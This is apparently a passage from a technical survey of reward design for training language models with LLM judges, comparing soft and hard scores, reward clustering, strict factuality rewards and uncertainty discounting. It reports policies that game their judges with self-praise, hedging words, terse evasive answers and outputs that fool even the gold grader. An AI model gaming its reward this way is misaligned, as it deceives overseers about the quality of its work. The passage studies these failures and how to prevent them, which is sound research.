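Across the six runs with an exploit, the best version's estimates were off by 120 steps in total, 82 of them in the format run. General coding agents based on Claude models were off by 269 to 420 steps in total. Monitors that examined answers one step at a time missed three of the six exploits, probably because self-praise or a favourite word looks harmless until it appears everywhere. The comparison covers only runs with an exploit, so it does not measure false alarms.

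The agent can get past the limits that Moya and colleagues proved for the training record because it also has outside knowledge, such as the fact that self-praise does not improve medical advice.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that requires no second judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, have it write answers, and measure how probable the same model finds those answers with and without the rubric:

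gap = average of [ log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric) ] per token

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, its correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak verifier's score was at or near its highest at the end of training, so it did not show that the panel's score had peaked. But the gap measures how well the model has learned the rubric, so it cannot show that the rubric itself rewards long, inaccurate answers.

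## Scoring with a judge's probabilities instead of its verdict

A judge that writes only "yes" or "no" has also computed a probability for each of those words. A soft score uses these probabilities instead of the word itself. To score an answer on one criterion, the training program reads the probabilities of the two permitted tokens and rescales them to add up to 1:

p(yes) = P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

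If the judge gives a grade on a scale, the program averages the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities:

soft score = Σ k · p(k)

Suppose a judge grades two answers from 1 to 9. For answer A, it gives a 55% probability to a grade of 8 and 45% to a 3. For answer B, it gives 95% to a 7 and 5% to a 6. A is ahead by 8 to 7 if we use the most likely grade, but B is ahead by 6.95 to 5.75 if we use the probability-weighted average.

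*Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, was an early use of such probabilities in training. A language model acted as the judge, choosing the better of two answers, labelled A and B, according to a written principle. The probabilities it gave the two letters were the targets for a second model that learned to score answers. This worked much better than targets of 0 and 1. However, when the judge reasoned before choosing, its reasoning usually settled on one answer, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Limiting them to between 40% and 60% improved the results.

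In the usual scoring model, the probability that A beats B depends on the gap between their scores. A target of 99% requires a gap of ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.6, while 60% requires only 0.41. The limits therefore prevented overconfident choices from producing extreme scores, but they could not recover which choices had been close before the judge reasoned.

### Tests on fixed answers

Averaging usually ranks answers better than taking the most likely grade. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods with four judges on two sets of answer pairs, and averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges graded answers one at a time without reasoning first, averaging raised accuracy on RewardBench, one of the two sets, from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

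Much of the gain came from ties, where the most likely grade was the same for both answers. Ties made up 17% of GPT-4o's pairs and 35% of Llama's, and the average still identified the better answer in about 70% of them.

Reasoning before grading reduced this advantage. It cut the standard deviation of GPT-4o's grades from about 10% of the scale to 4%, which left the average close to the most likely grade. Across the four judges, removing the reasoning raised accuracy on RewardBench by 6.5 percentage points when the average was used, but by only 1.4 points when the most likely grade was used.

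Wang and colleagues also tried a risk-averse score, which subtracts a measure of how far the grades spread below their average. In the example above, this takes 1.8 off answer A but only 0.2 off answer B. The risk-averse score raised accuracy slightly, from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama.

Ties are common partly because judges give high grades to most answers. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested 12 judges on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Some judges gave even the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model graded the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same grade in 42.5%.

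Probability-weighted grades generally matched or beat ordinary grades at choosing between two answers, by up to 5 points on average. The probability of "yes" also worked well for choosing between answers, but it was usually close to 0 or 1, so it agreed less closely with graded ratings of quality. For judges whose output probabilities were poor, Girrbach and colleagues got better results from a probe, a small classifier trained on the judge's internal activations.

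These tests measure ranking, which can be good even if the probabilities are badly calibrated. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to predict what share of people would prefer one answer to another. Their reward for a stated probability p was

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if a given person prefers the second answer and 0 otherwise. If 70% of people prefer it, a judge that reports 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while a judge that reports 1 earns 0.70. The judge therefore does best by reporting the true share.

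The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the judges' probabilities and the actual frequencies. Temperature scaling is a correction that divides the model's raw scores by one fitted constant before turning them into probabilities.

| Judge | Raw token probabilities | Temperature scaling | Trained with the reward above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 21.0 | 15.3 | 10.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.9 | 8.3 | 8.8 |

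Li and colleagues simulated the people by having Gemini-2.5-Flash vote under randomly chosen personas, so the results show that a judge can learn a spread of opinions, but not that it has learned the spread among real people. A 50% from such a judge also means something different from a 50% about whether an answer is correct, because people can be evenly split even when nobody doubts the facts.

### What GRPO does to a soft score

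GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The table shows the effect on three groups, where hard labels count any score above 0.5 as a pass.

| Judge's scores | Advantages from soft scores | Advantages from hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.55, 0.45, 0.05 | 1.41, 0.16, −0.16, −1.41 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| One at 0.51, seven at 0.49 | 2.65 for the first, −0.38 for the rest | 2.65 for the first, −0.38 for the rest |
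| One at 0.03, seven at 0.01 | 2.65 for the first, −0.38 for the rest | 0 for all |

In the first group, soft scores work as intended. The two borderline answers have little influence, while hard labels give them as much influence as the clear pass and the clear failure.

In the second group, the advantages are the same as with hard labels, so the judge's uncertainty is lost again. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive constant, does not change GRPO's advantages. If a group contains only two different scores, the advantages therefore depend on how many answers have each score, not on the scores themselves. For the same reason, limiting probabilities to between 40% and 60% would not change the advantages in a group where every probability had been 0 or 1.

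The third group shows a risk that hard labels avoid. The judge gives all eight answers a very low probability of being correct, so hard labels would leave the model unchanged. With soft scores, the model learns as strongly from a difference of two percentage points as it would from a single clear pass. Soft scores would turn many groups with identical pass-or-fail marks into training data, which helps if small differences in the judge's probabilities track quality and does harm otherwise.

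Soft scores also make it easier for a policy to learn to exploit a judge's flaws. If an added phrase raises p(yes) for a wrong answer from 5% to 30%, the hard label stays the same, but a soft score can reward the phrase immediately. The policy can then keep adding to the phrase until the judge passes the answer.

A rubric with many criteria reduces the problem in the second group, because a difference of 0.02 on one criterion has little effect on the total when the answers differ clearly on others. The judge's doubt is still hidden from the optimizer when the uncertain criterion is the main difference between the answers.

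Another solution is to subtract the group's average without dividing by its standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. In the second group, the leading answer then gets an advantage of 0.0175 from soft scores, compared with 0.875 from hard labels. Common optimizers rescale the overall size of an update, so the size of a group's advantages matters only relative to other groups. Here the doubtful group counts for one-fiftieth as much as a group with one certain pass.

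When a judge compresses its grades into a narrow range, this change also makes real differences in quality count for little. It provides almost no protection against confident errors either. If the judge gives one wrong answer 0.99 and the other seven answers 0.01, the first answer's advantage is 0.86, nearly the same as with hard labels.

### Soft and hard scores from the same judges

*SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of the two rewards in training. Its method trains a language model on questions without using reference answers or an outside grader. A frozen copy of the original model writes a rubric for each question, then judges new answers against it. The copy reasons briefly about each criterion, and the method calculates the probability the copy gives to "true" relative to "false".

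SERPO also keeps a small archive of good, middling and bad answers to each question. It uses the archive to drop criteria that fail to separate good answers from bad ones, and to rescale the scores:

rescaled score = (score − average for bad answers) / (average for good answers − average for bad answers)

The program limits the rescaled score to between 0 and 1. If bad answers average 0.6 on a criterion and good ones average 0.9, a score of 0.75 becomes 0.5, and anything above 0.9 becomes 1. Rescaling spreads out scores that had bunched together, but the result is no longer the probability that the answer meets the criterion.

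The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. GPT-5.1, which was not used in training, graded the HealthBench answers.

| Version | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 32.3 |
| Full method | 49.8 |
| Hard verdicts instead of probabilities | 46.7 |
| Rubric never revised | 43.5 |
| Judge trained instead of frozen | 43.2 |

Replacing the probabilities with hard verdicts lowered the HealthBench score by 3.1 points, about half the drop caused by either of the other two changes. On two medical benchmarks that the model had not trained on, scores fell by 1.5 points and 0.1 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the HealthBench drop to ties between borderline answers.

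Both versions used the same judge, but the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the reward. The judge's scores also determine which answers enter the archive and which criteria are kept, so part of the gain may come from better rubrics. The experiment also measured the final quality of the answers, not how often the judge gave credit that a stronger grader would have refused. Soft scores could have helped by breaking ties without reducing reward hacking.

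Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, report a larger difference. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with two judges, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, each of which graded an answer against the whole rubric. The model scored 0.295 on HealthBench when trained with whole-number grades and 0.364 when trained with probability-weighted grades. Both versions of the training ignored answers on which the judges strongly disagreed.

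Besides using different grades, the soft version gave more weight to whichever judge had the narrower spread of probabilities, and it used a five-point scale, whereas the method's standard scale for whole-number grades has ten points. The version with whole-number grades did worse than training with either judge alone (0.338 and 0.339), so a weak baseline accounts for some of the gap. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the final grader, although a grader from another model family gave similar rankings.

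Without the filter for disagreement, the soft version scored 0.330, slightly below either judge alone. The measure of confidence also mattered. Liu and colleagues normally weighted each judge by 1 / (1 + variance of its grades). When they instead used the probability of the judge's most likely grade, the score on a subset of 1,000 questions fell from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained model's 0.266.

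### A small probe and a larger yes-or-no judge

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy with a judge of only 1.7 billion parameters. The paper freezes the judge and fits a linear probe to its internal activations, using GPT-4o's yes-or-no labels for 500 answers. These labels cost about $2.43. The probe outputs a probability for each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average of these probabilities.

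Training with the probe raised the policy's score on science rubrics from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote yes-or-no verdicts raised it to 0.594, and the judge needed 10.7 times as much computing time as the probe. The scores come from 100 questions, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.573 to 0.708 for the probe and 0.523 to 0.662 for the judge), so the probe may not be better.

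The comparison also provides little evidence about soft scores, because the judges differed in size, training and readout. The probe had been trained on GPT-4o's labels, while the larger judge had no such training. GPT-4o was also the final grader, which could favour a policy trained on the probe's imitation of its labels.

A third run shows more clearly what soft scores contribute, because it used a probe on the same 8-billion-parameter model that produced the yes-or-no verdicts. In the table, agreement is measured against GPT-4o's labels on a fixed set of answers, with equal weight given to "yes" and "no" labels. The average reward is taken over 32 answers sampled late in training.

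| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Average reward in training | GPT-4o's score for the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, probe | 0.835 | 0.911 | 0.643 |
| 8B, probe | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.506 |
| 8B, yes or no | 0.609 | 0.706 | 0.594 |

The 8B probe agreed best with GPT-4o on the fixed answers but trained the worst of the three policies. It gave every sampled answer a reward above 0.95, although GPT-4o gave the policy's answers to the test questions an average of only 0.506. The gap is much smaller for the yes-or-no judge. The sample is small and came from different questions, but it suggests that the policy had learned to exploit the probe. (The probes used in training were also fitted to fewer labels than those in the agreement test.)

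Xie and colleagues suggest that the 8B probe's rewards were too similar to rank the answers. The rewards' standard deviation within a group averaged 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the smaller probe and 0.102 for the yes-or-no judge. But GRPO's usual formula scales even such a small spread up to advantages of the normal size. The policy may therefore have learned from differences of a twentieth of a percentage point, which probably had little to do with quality.

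On fixed answers, most of a probe's advantage over written verdicts comes from accuracy. For the 8B model, agreement with GPT-4o was 0.609 for written verdicts, 0.756 for the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and 0.864 for the probe. This measure rounds every probability to a yes or a no, so none of this improvement comes from preserving doubt. Xie and colleagues did not use the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as a reward in training.

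Judge size can affect hacking separately from the readout. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on grade-school mathematics against judges that had no reference answers. The judges accepted more and more answers, but accuracy rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings of model and judge. Within a model family, the larger judge was fooled less deeply. The larger of the two probes, by contrast, trained the worse policy, which is another reason not to attribute differences between judges to a single cause.

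### Judges that reason first

Soft scores do not prevent reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on the probability-weighted average of a judge's grades from 0 to 9. The gold grader, a larger model called gpt-oss-120b, supplied the grades that the judges learned to imitate, then graded the policies during training.

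With judges that graded immediately, most policies eventually received the maximum reward of 9 while their gold scores fell. Judges with up to 14 billion parameters delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but every policy showed severe hacking by the end. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric written by the gold grader did not prevent the hacking.

When the judges reasoned before grading, the policies' gold scores kept rising. A judge's agreement with the gold grader on fixed answers did not predict how well it would train policies. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9 on agreement, where 100 is perfect, and a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason scored 87.8, but the smaller judge trained policies with much higher gold scores.

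However, those gold scores did not reflect better answers. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a highly rated policy and found that it had learned to write answers that misled both the gold grader and the judge used in training. The same outputs earned high scores from GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark. The gold grader could detect how policies exploited the judges that graded immediately, but it missed the exploit that came from training with at least one reasoning judge.

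The advantage in gold scores also depended on how the judges were trained to reason. Judges that had not imitated the gold grader's reasoning were hacked in the usual way, and those trained to reason only briefly did worse than those that reasoned at length. Some of the advantage may therefore come from copying the gold grader's reasoning, including its weaknesses.

Reasoning usually concentrates a judge's probabilities, as the tests on fixed answers found, so more spread-out probabilities are unlikely to explain the higher gold scores. Having the judge reason several times and counting its votes can recover the lost uncertainty, but it may not improve calibration. In tests by Li and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B's average calibration gap was 14.0 points with ten votes and 12.9 with a single reading of its token probabilities. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the gaps were 21.7 and 21.0.

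Liu and colleagues tracked hacking but had no version with hard verdicts, while the SERPO experiment had hard verdicts but did not track hacking. A matched test would train two policies with the same judge, one on its probabilities and one on its verdicts, and have a stronger grader score both throughout training. Yang and colleagues, who used such a grader to study rubric dropout, explain that scores are needed throughout because a judge that is always too generous by the same amount raises its own scores but cannot make the stronger grader's score fall while the judge's score rises.

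### Weighting verdicts by item response theory

Yazdani and colleagues applied item response theory to rubrics. Their method keeps the hard verdicts but gives more weight to criteria that sharply separate good answers from poor ones.

Suppose a rubric has a sharp criterion with discrimination a = 2 and a weak one with a = 0.5, both with difficulty b = 0, and quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward is the most probable quality.

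| Sharp criterion | Weak criterion | Most probable quality |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 0.66 |
| Pass | Fail | 0.36 |
| Fail | Pass | −0.36 |
| Fail | Fail | −0.66 |

A plain count would give the two middle rows the same reward. Item response theory gives them different rewards because passing the sharp criterion is better evidence of quality. Like soft scores, it can break ties between answers, but it doesn't use the judge's confidence.

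It also makes doubt about the sharp criterion affect the reward more. If an answer fails the weak criterion, raising the judge's probability that it passes the sharp one from 49% to 51% raises the reward from −0.66 to 0.36. If an answer passes the sharp criterion, the same change on the weak one raises the reward only from 0.36 to 0.66.

Yazdani and colleagues report that the method needs fewer judge calls and shortens training steps while keeping the gains of ordinary GRPO. They ran each method only once, so their results are weaker evidence about training than those of Liu and colleagues, who saw hacking repeatedly across policies and judge sizes. If a comes from the judge's own verdicts, a criterion that the judge often misgrades should get a lower value and count for less, but a 51% pass on any given answer would still count the same as a 99% pass.

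## Making rewards coarser or smaller where the grader is unsure

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reward model with a continuous score is less safe than one that returns a hard pass or fail label. A continuous score almost never gives two answers the same value, even when they are equally good, so a policy can learn whatever earns the higher score, such as a turn of phrase that has nothing to do with quality. The paper calls this fault oversensitivity and proposes making the reward coarser.

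### Equally good answers with different scores

Suppose a user asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The table gives the scores that ArmoRM, a public reward model, assigned to eight possible answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | 0.084 |
| Simona Halep | Yes | 0.074 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | 0.042 |
| Jack Sock | No | 0.035 |
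| Robert Farah | Yes | 0.032 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | 0.031 |
| Martina Hingis | No | 0.031 |

The gap between Djokovic and Cabal, who both won, is larger than the gap between Djokovic and Sock, who did not. Viswanathan and colleagues use two measures to separate these problems, with a tolerance ε below which a gap counts as a tie:

discriminative ability = P(score of a > score of b + ε, given that a is better than b)

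specificity = P(scores of a and b differ by at most ε, given that they are equally good)

With a tolerance of 0.008, ArmoRM ranks the correct answer higher in 7 of the 12 pairs that contain one correct and one wrong answer, so its discriminative ability is 58%. It ties only 3 of the 16 pairs of equally good answers, so its specificity is 19% and its oversensitivity, which is 1 minus specificity, is 81%.

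Benchmarks for reward models mostly measure how well a model tells better answers from worse ones, because they assume that one answer in each comparison is better. A model can therefore get a perfect score and still be oversensitive to small differences between answers. GRPO makes this worse because it magnifies small gaps in reward.

### A threshold in the right place

Viswanathan and colleagues prove that a threshold can do better than the score it came from. They assume that every answer is either good (u = 1) or bad (u = 0), and that

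score = s · u + d + noise

where s and d are constants and the noise is uniformly distributed between −s/2 and s/2. If s is 10 and d is 0, bad answers score between −5 and 5, and good ones between 5 and 15. With the tolerance ε measured in units of s, the raw score has

discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε(2 − ε)

With no tolerance, the raw score ranks every good answer above every bad one but never produces a tie, so the average of the two measures is 1/2. The best tolerance is ε = 2/3, where the measures are 7/9 and 8/9 and average 5/6. A threshold at 5 gives every good answer a 1 and every bad answer a 0, so both measures are 1.

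These assumptions rule out false positives, since no bad answer ever outscores a good one. The paper also proves a version with normally distributed noise, where the score ranges of good and bad answers overlap. A threshold halfway between the two means is no longer perfect, but it still has a higher average than the raw score at every tolerance from 0 up to 1. If the means are four standard deviations apart, the threshold reaches about 96% on both measures, while the raw score averages 89% at its best tolerance. Without a tolerance, the raw score would rank a good answer above a bad one 99.8% of the time, so the threshold loses some real differences as it removes false ones. The average counts these two kinds of error equally, though they may not be equally harmful in a given task.

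### Reward clustering

In practice, nobody knows where the threshold belongs, and answers may have more than two levels of quality. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore group the answers to each prompt, using a method they call reward clustering:

1. Run the reward model on each answer four times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's units each time. The spread of the scores gives a standard deviation σ for that answer.
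2. For each pair of answers, calculate the probability that their scores differ by less than a chosen amount Δ, treating the scores as independent and normally distributed.
3. Merge answers into clusters in which every pair has a probability above a cutoff, such as 80%.
4. Rank the clusters by their average score, and give all the answers in a cluster the same whole-number reward.

If one answer in a group of eight scores 0.51 and the rest score 0.49, clustering may give all eight the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from a gap that GRPO would otherwise have magnified.

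This is consistent with Blackwell's result that extra information never hurts someone who uses it correctly. GRPO does not use the scores correctly because it treats every gap between them as real. The clustering program uses the scores and their estimated uncertainty to decide which gaps to keep, then discards the rest.

With any cutoff above 50%, two answers merge only if their scores are less than Δ apart, and greater uncertainty makes merging harder. Suppose Δ is 10 and two scores are 7 apart. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, the probability that they differ by less than 10 is 86%. If each has a standard deviation of 5, the probability falls to 66%. A cutoff between those values merges the answers in the first case but not in the second. The method merges answers that are confidently similar, but it can keep answers apart when the gap between them is doubtful. Using 3, 4,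 8 or 12 dropout runs made almost no difference to the results, which suggests that they depend in large part on the choice of Δ.

### What clustering changed

Viswanathan and colleagues tested four reward models on prompts with several equally good answers. They chose Δ and the cutoff using 13 handwritten prompts. The table shows each measure in percent, before and after clustering. The last column gives the average for a simpler method, which assigns 1 to answers above the group's median score and 0 to the rest.

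| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average | Average with median threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 70.8 → 74.9 | 64.0 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.7 → 73.2 | 63.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 69.2 → 80.6 | 62.9 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 64.4 → 70.7 | 62.2 |

For all four models, clustering improved the average, while the median threshold did worse than the raw scores. A median splits the answers in half regardless of their quality. In the Wimbledon example, it would put two of the six winners in the same group as the two wrong answers. Coarser rewards therefore help only if the group boundaries fall between levels of quality.

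The gain in specificity came with lower scores on the benchmark's usual accuracy measure. That measure requires every good answer to outscore every bad one, so a single wrong merge fails the whole prompt. GRM fell from 83.3% to 35.3% and Skywork V1 from 99.0% to 74.5%.

Researchers tested whether clustering stops a policy from learning an irrelevant preference. They trained reward models on pairs of answers, most of which differed in whether they followed the user's instructions. In the other 10% or 20% of pairs, both answers were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly". With 20% of these pairs, a policy trained on the raw score hedged more and more, and eventually followed instructions less well. When asked a riddle whose answer was a casino, it put "possibly" into almost every clause. A policy trained with clustering hedged less and kept its ability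 to follow instructions.

This reward model had learned to prefer hedging, so soft outputs might not have revealed much uncertainty. Clustering helped because the model preferred correct answers more strongly than it preferred hedging. It would not remove an irrelevant preference as strong as the one for correct answers.

Viswanathan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the four reward models, using two strengths of the penalty for moving away from the original model. They tested the trained models on instruction following and two sets of mathematics problems, with three runs per setting. Clustering improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons and worsened them by that much in none.

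With only three runs, the standard is loose and can miss failures. On the MATH benchmark, one clustered run with Skywork V2 began answering the examples in the prompt instead of the question. The average fell from 51.6% to 33.4%, but the spread between runs was too wide for the drop to count as significant. Some of the gains are also just reductions in the damage done by training. With the weaker penalty, clustering raised the MATH score of the policy trained on GRM from 39.5% to 45.9%, but the untrained model scored 47.2%. All the training used one base model and one algorithm, GRPO.

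### All-or-nothing rewards for factual answers

A coarse reward can also prevent a policy from collecting partial credit. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to make fewer false statements. For each answer, a program retrieved relevant passages from web pages, and a second language model checked whether they contradicted the answer. The reward was 1 if it found no contradictions and 0 otherwise.

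They compared the all-or-nothing reward with VeriScore, which splits an answer into separate claims and rewards the share that the passages support. Under VeriScore, an answer with six supported claims out of ten gets 0.6. Adding ten trivial claims that the passages support raises the reward to 16/20, or 0.8, without correcting any errors. The all-or-nothing reward stays at 0 until the contradictions are gone.

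The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. Higher is better for AlpacaEval, which measures general answer quality, and lower is better for the other two columns.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

In biographies, the all-or-nothing reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions, the model learned to say "I don't know", which also earned a 1. It did so on 55% of the questions in one set, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22% to 40%.

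The successful reward was strict as well as coarse, because one contradiction failed the whole answer. Coarseness alone was not enough, since training still made answers worse when Chen and colleagues turned VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward with a threshold of 0.5. When they instead had the verifier from the all-or-nothing method rate factual accuracy from 0 to 10, the policy exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles.

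A policy can exploit a strict reward by saying very little. When the penalty for moving away from the original model was too weak, the policy wrote short, uninformative answers that contained nothing for the verifier to contradict. The verifier also passes any false claim that the retrieved passages do not mention.

### False positives in games

Huang, Liu and colleagues found a similar advantage for strict rewards in three game environments (*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, 2024). A vision-language model compared an agent's recent behaviour with a written instruction and rewarded the agent based on their similarity. The similarity score often missed differences that mattered, such as the order of two steps. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that had to fetch a key received rewards for falling off cliffs. Agents trained with these similarity rewards did worse on average than an agent that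 received extra rewards only for exploring.

Huang and colleagues compared false negatives and false positives by adding each to an otherwise perfect reward. In one version, they removed some of the rewards for real progress. In the other, they kept all of those rewards but added a small, one-time reward at some irrelevant places. The false positives did more harm. A false reward gives the agent a reason to go to the wrong place, while an agent that misses a reward may earn another later.

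Their remedy gives a reward of 1 the first time the similarity passes a high threshold, and no further reward for the same instruction. They use examples of real successes to set the threshold so that a chosen share of successes, such as 90%, would pass. This controls how many successes the reward misses, but it does not guarantee a limit on false positives, because the examples contain no failures.

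The one-time reward improved scores by 36.5% on average across two reward models and three environments, but most of the gain came from Minigrid, where scores rose by 151% with one model and 53% with the other. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they changed by −3.5% and +0.6%. Also lowering the reward for instructions that the model credited too often helped in Minigrid and *Montezuma's Revenge* but reduced scores in the third environment, Crafter.

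### Why averaging is not enough

A designer who wants to keep a continuous score could average a reward model's scores over several runs with dropout. Viswanathan and colleagues tried this with the same four dropout runs that clustering uses, and the averages did not improve on the raw scores for any of the four reward models.

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, explain why random dropout does not stop an optimizer. Let r_u(x) be the reward for image x when dropout switches off the random set of units u. This set does not depend on the image, so

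average over x and u of r_u(x) = average over x of R(x)

where R(x) is the average of r_u(x) over all possible sets u. Training against the randomly changing reward therefore has the same goal as training against R, which is just another fixed reward. Without some other restraint, the best policy produces only the images with the highest R. This fits an earlier experiment in which an image generator collapsed onto a narrow range of images even with dropout rates above 95%.

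Averaging may still produce a more accurate reward, but it discards the disagreement between runs. Suppose one answer scores 9, 9, 9 and 1 on four runs, while another scores 7 every time. Both average 7. Subtracting the standard deviation gives 3.5 for the first and 7 for the second, so the answer on which the runs agree now earns a higher reward. The adjusted reward is also fixed, and a policy can exploit it wherever all the runs make the same mistake.

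### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces scores by division instead of subtraction:

adjusted score = μ / (1 + λ(α · σ_m + β · σ_h))

Here μ is the average of several learned estimates of an action's value, σ_m is the disagreement between those estimates, and σ_h is the disagreement between people who rated the action. The designer chooses λ, α and β. If the uncertainty term added to the 1 also equals 1, the score halves, so a 4 becomes a 2 and ranks below a 3 that has no uncertainty.

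Singha prefers division because subtraction can cut a useful reward to zero or below. But division works as intended only for positive scores. Dividing an uncertain −4 by 2 gives −2, which ranks above a −3 that has no uncertainty, so the discount favours the uncertain action. A designer who uses negative rewards for hazards would need to shift the scores above zero or subtract instead.

In a 10×10 grid with three traps that gave a misleading reward, discounting rewards for uncertainty cut visits to the traps by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274 over the last 100 episodes. A smaller test separated the effect of estimating uncertainty from the effect of discounting for it. The ordinary agent visited the trap 16.2 times, an agent that estimated both kinds of uncertainty but did not discount its rewards visited 13.5 times, and the full method reduced this to about zero. Avoiding the trap was not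 enough to do the task well, since the agent's true return rose only from −19.8 to −4.0 and reaching the goal was worth 10.

The tests also made the traps easy to recognize as uncertain, because the raters disagreed about them. Of the three human raters Singha simulated, one gave steady ratings, one found the traps moderately appealing, and one gave them highly variable ratings. The method assumes that larger reward errors come with more disagreement, so if all the raters and value estimates had made the same mistake, it would not have discounted the reward.

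With GRPO, discounting rewards for uncertainty only has an effect if the discount differs between answers in a group, because shifting or rescaling all of the group's rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. If a judge is equally unsure about every answer in a group, the discount would not reduce its influence.

### Protecting the sign of the advantage

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) applies the discount to the advantage instead of the reward. An error that flips an advantage's sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction. The paper's method, SignCert-PO, estimates the smallest change in the reward model that would flip the sign.

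Many reward models first turn an answer into a list of numbers, called features, then compute the score as a weighted sum of them. For answer j, the smallest change in the weights that can flip the sign is

radius_j = |A_j| / (distance between the answer's features and the group's average features)

where A_j is the advantage without division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO. The method then multiplies the advantage by

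1 − ε / radius_j

where ε is the size of the change to guard against. Suppose two answers have advantages of 0.6 and 0.1, and both are at a distance of 2 from the average features. Their radii are 0.3 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the advantages become 0.4 and −0.1. The clear advantage shrinks by a third, while the fragile one changes sign, so training makes that answer slightly less likely.

The method sets ε so that a fixed share of the answers in each batch have their signs reversed. In one set of tests this share was 40%. Some signs would be reversed even with a perfect reward model, so the share has to suit the model's quality.

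Ono and colleagues trained small language models to write summaries and to follow general instructions (the AlpacaFarm benchmark). A stronger grader compared their answers with reference answers, and the table shows how often it preferred the trained model's. The last column gives the best result from three other methods designed to limit reward hacking.

| Model and task | Before training | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO | Best other method |
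|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% | 47.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% | 38.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instructions | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% | 48.6% |

SignCert-PO had the highest score in five of the six settings and took about as long per step as Dr. GRPO. The largest gain came with the smallest summary model, whose reward model was also small. On the instruction task, ordinary training made both models worse than before, while SignCert-PO improved them. But the researchers used the stronger grader's results to tune every method, so a developer without such a grader might tune them less well.

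The radius was a useful warning on these tasks, since the reward model and the stronger grader agreed more often on the sign of an answer's advantage when the radius was larger. But it measures only how easily the reward model's output would change that sign. If the reward model scores a bad answer far above the others, the radius can be large and the answer keeps most of its advantage. SignCert-PO also still needed the penalty for moving away from the original model. When Ono and colleagues cut that penalty to a tenth of its usual strength, the stronger grader's scores collapsed with both SignCert-PO and Dr. GRPO.
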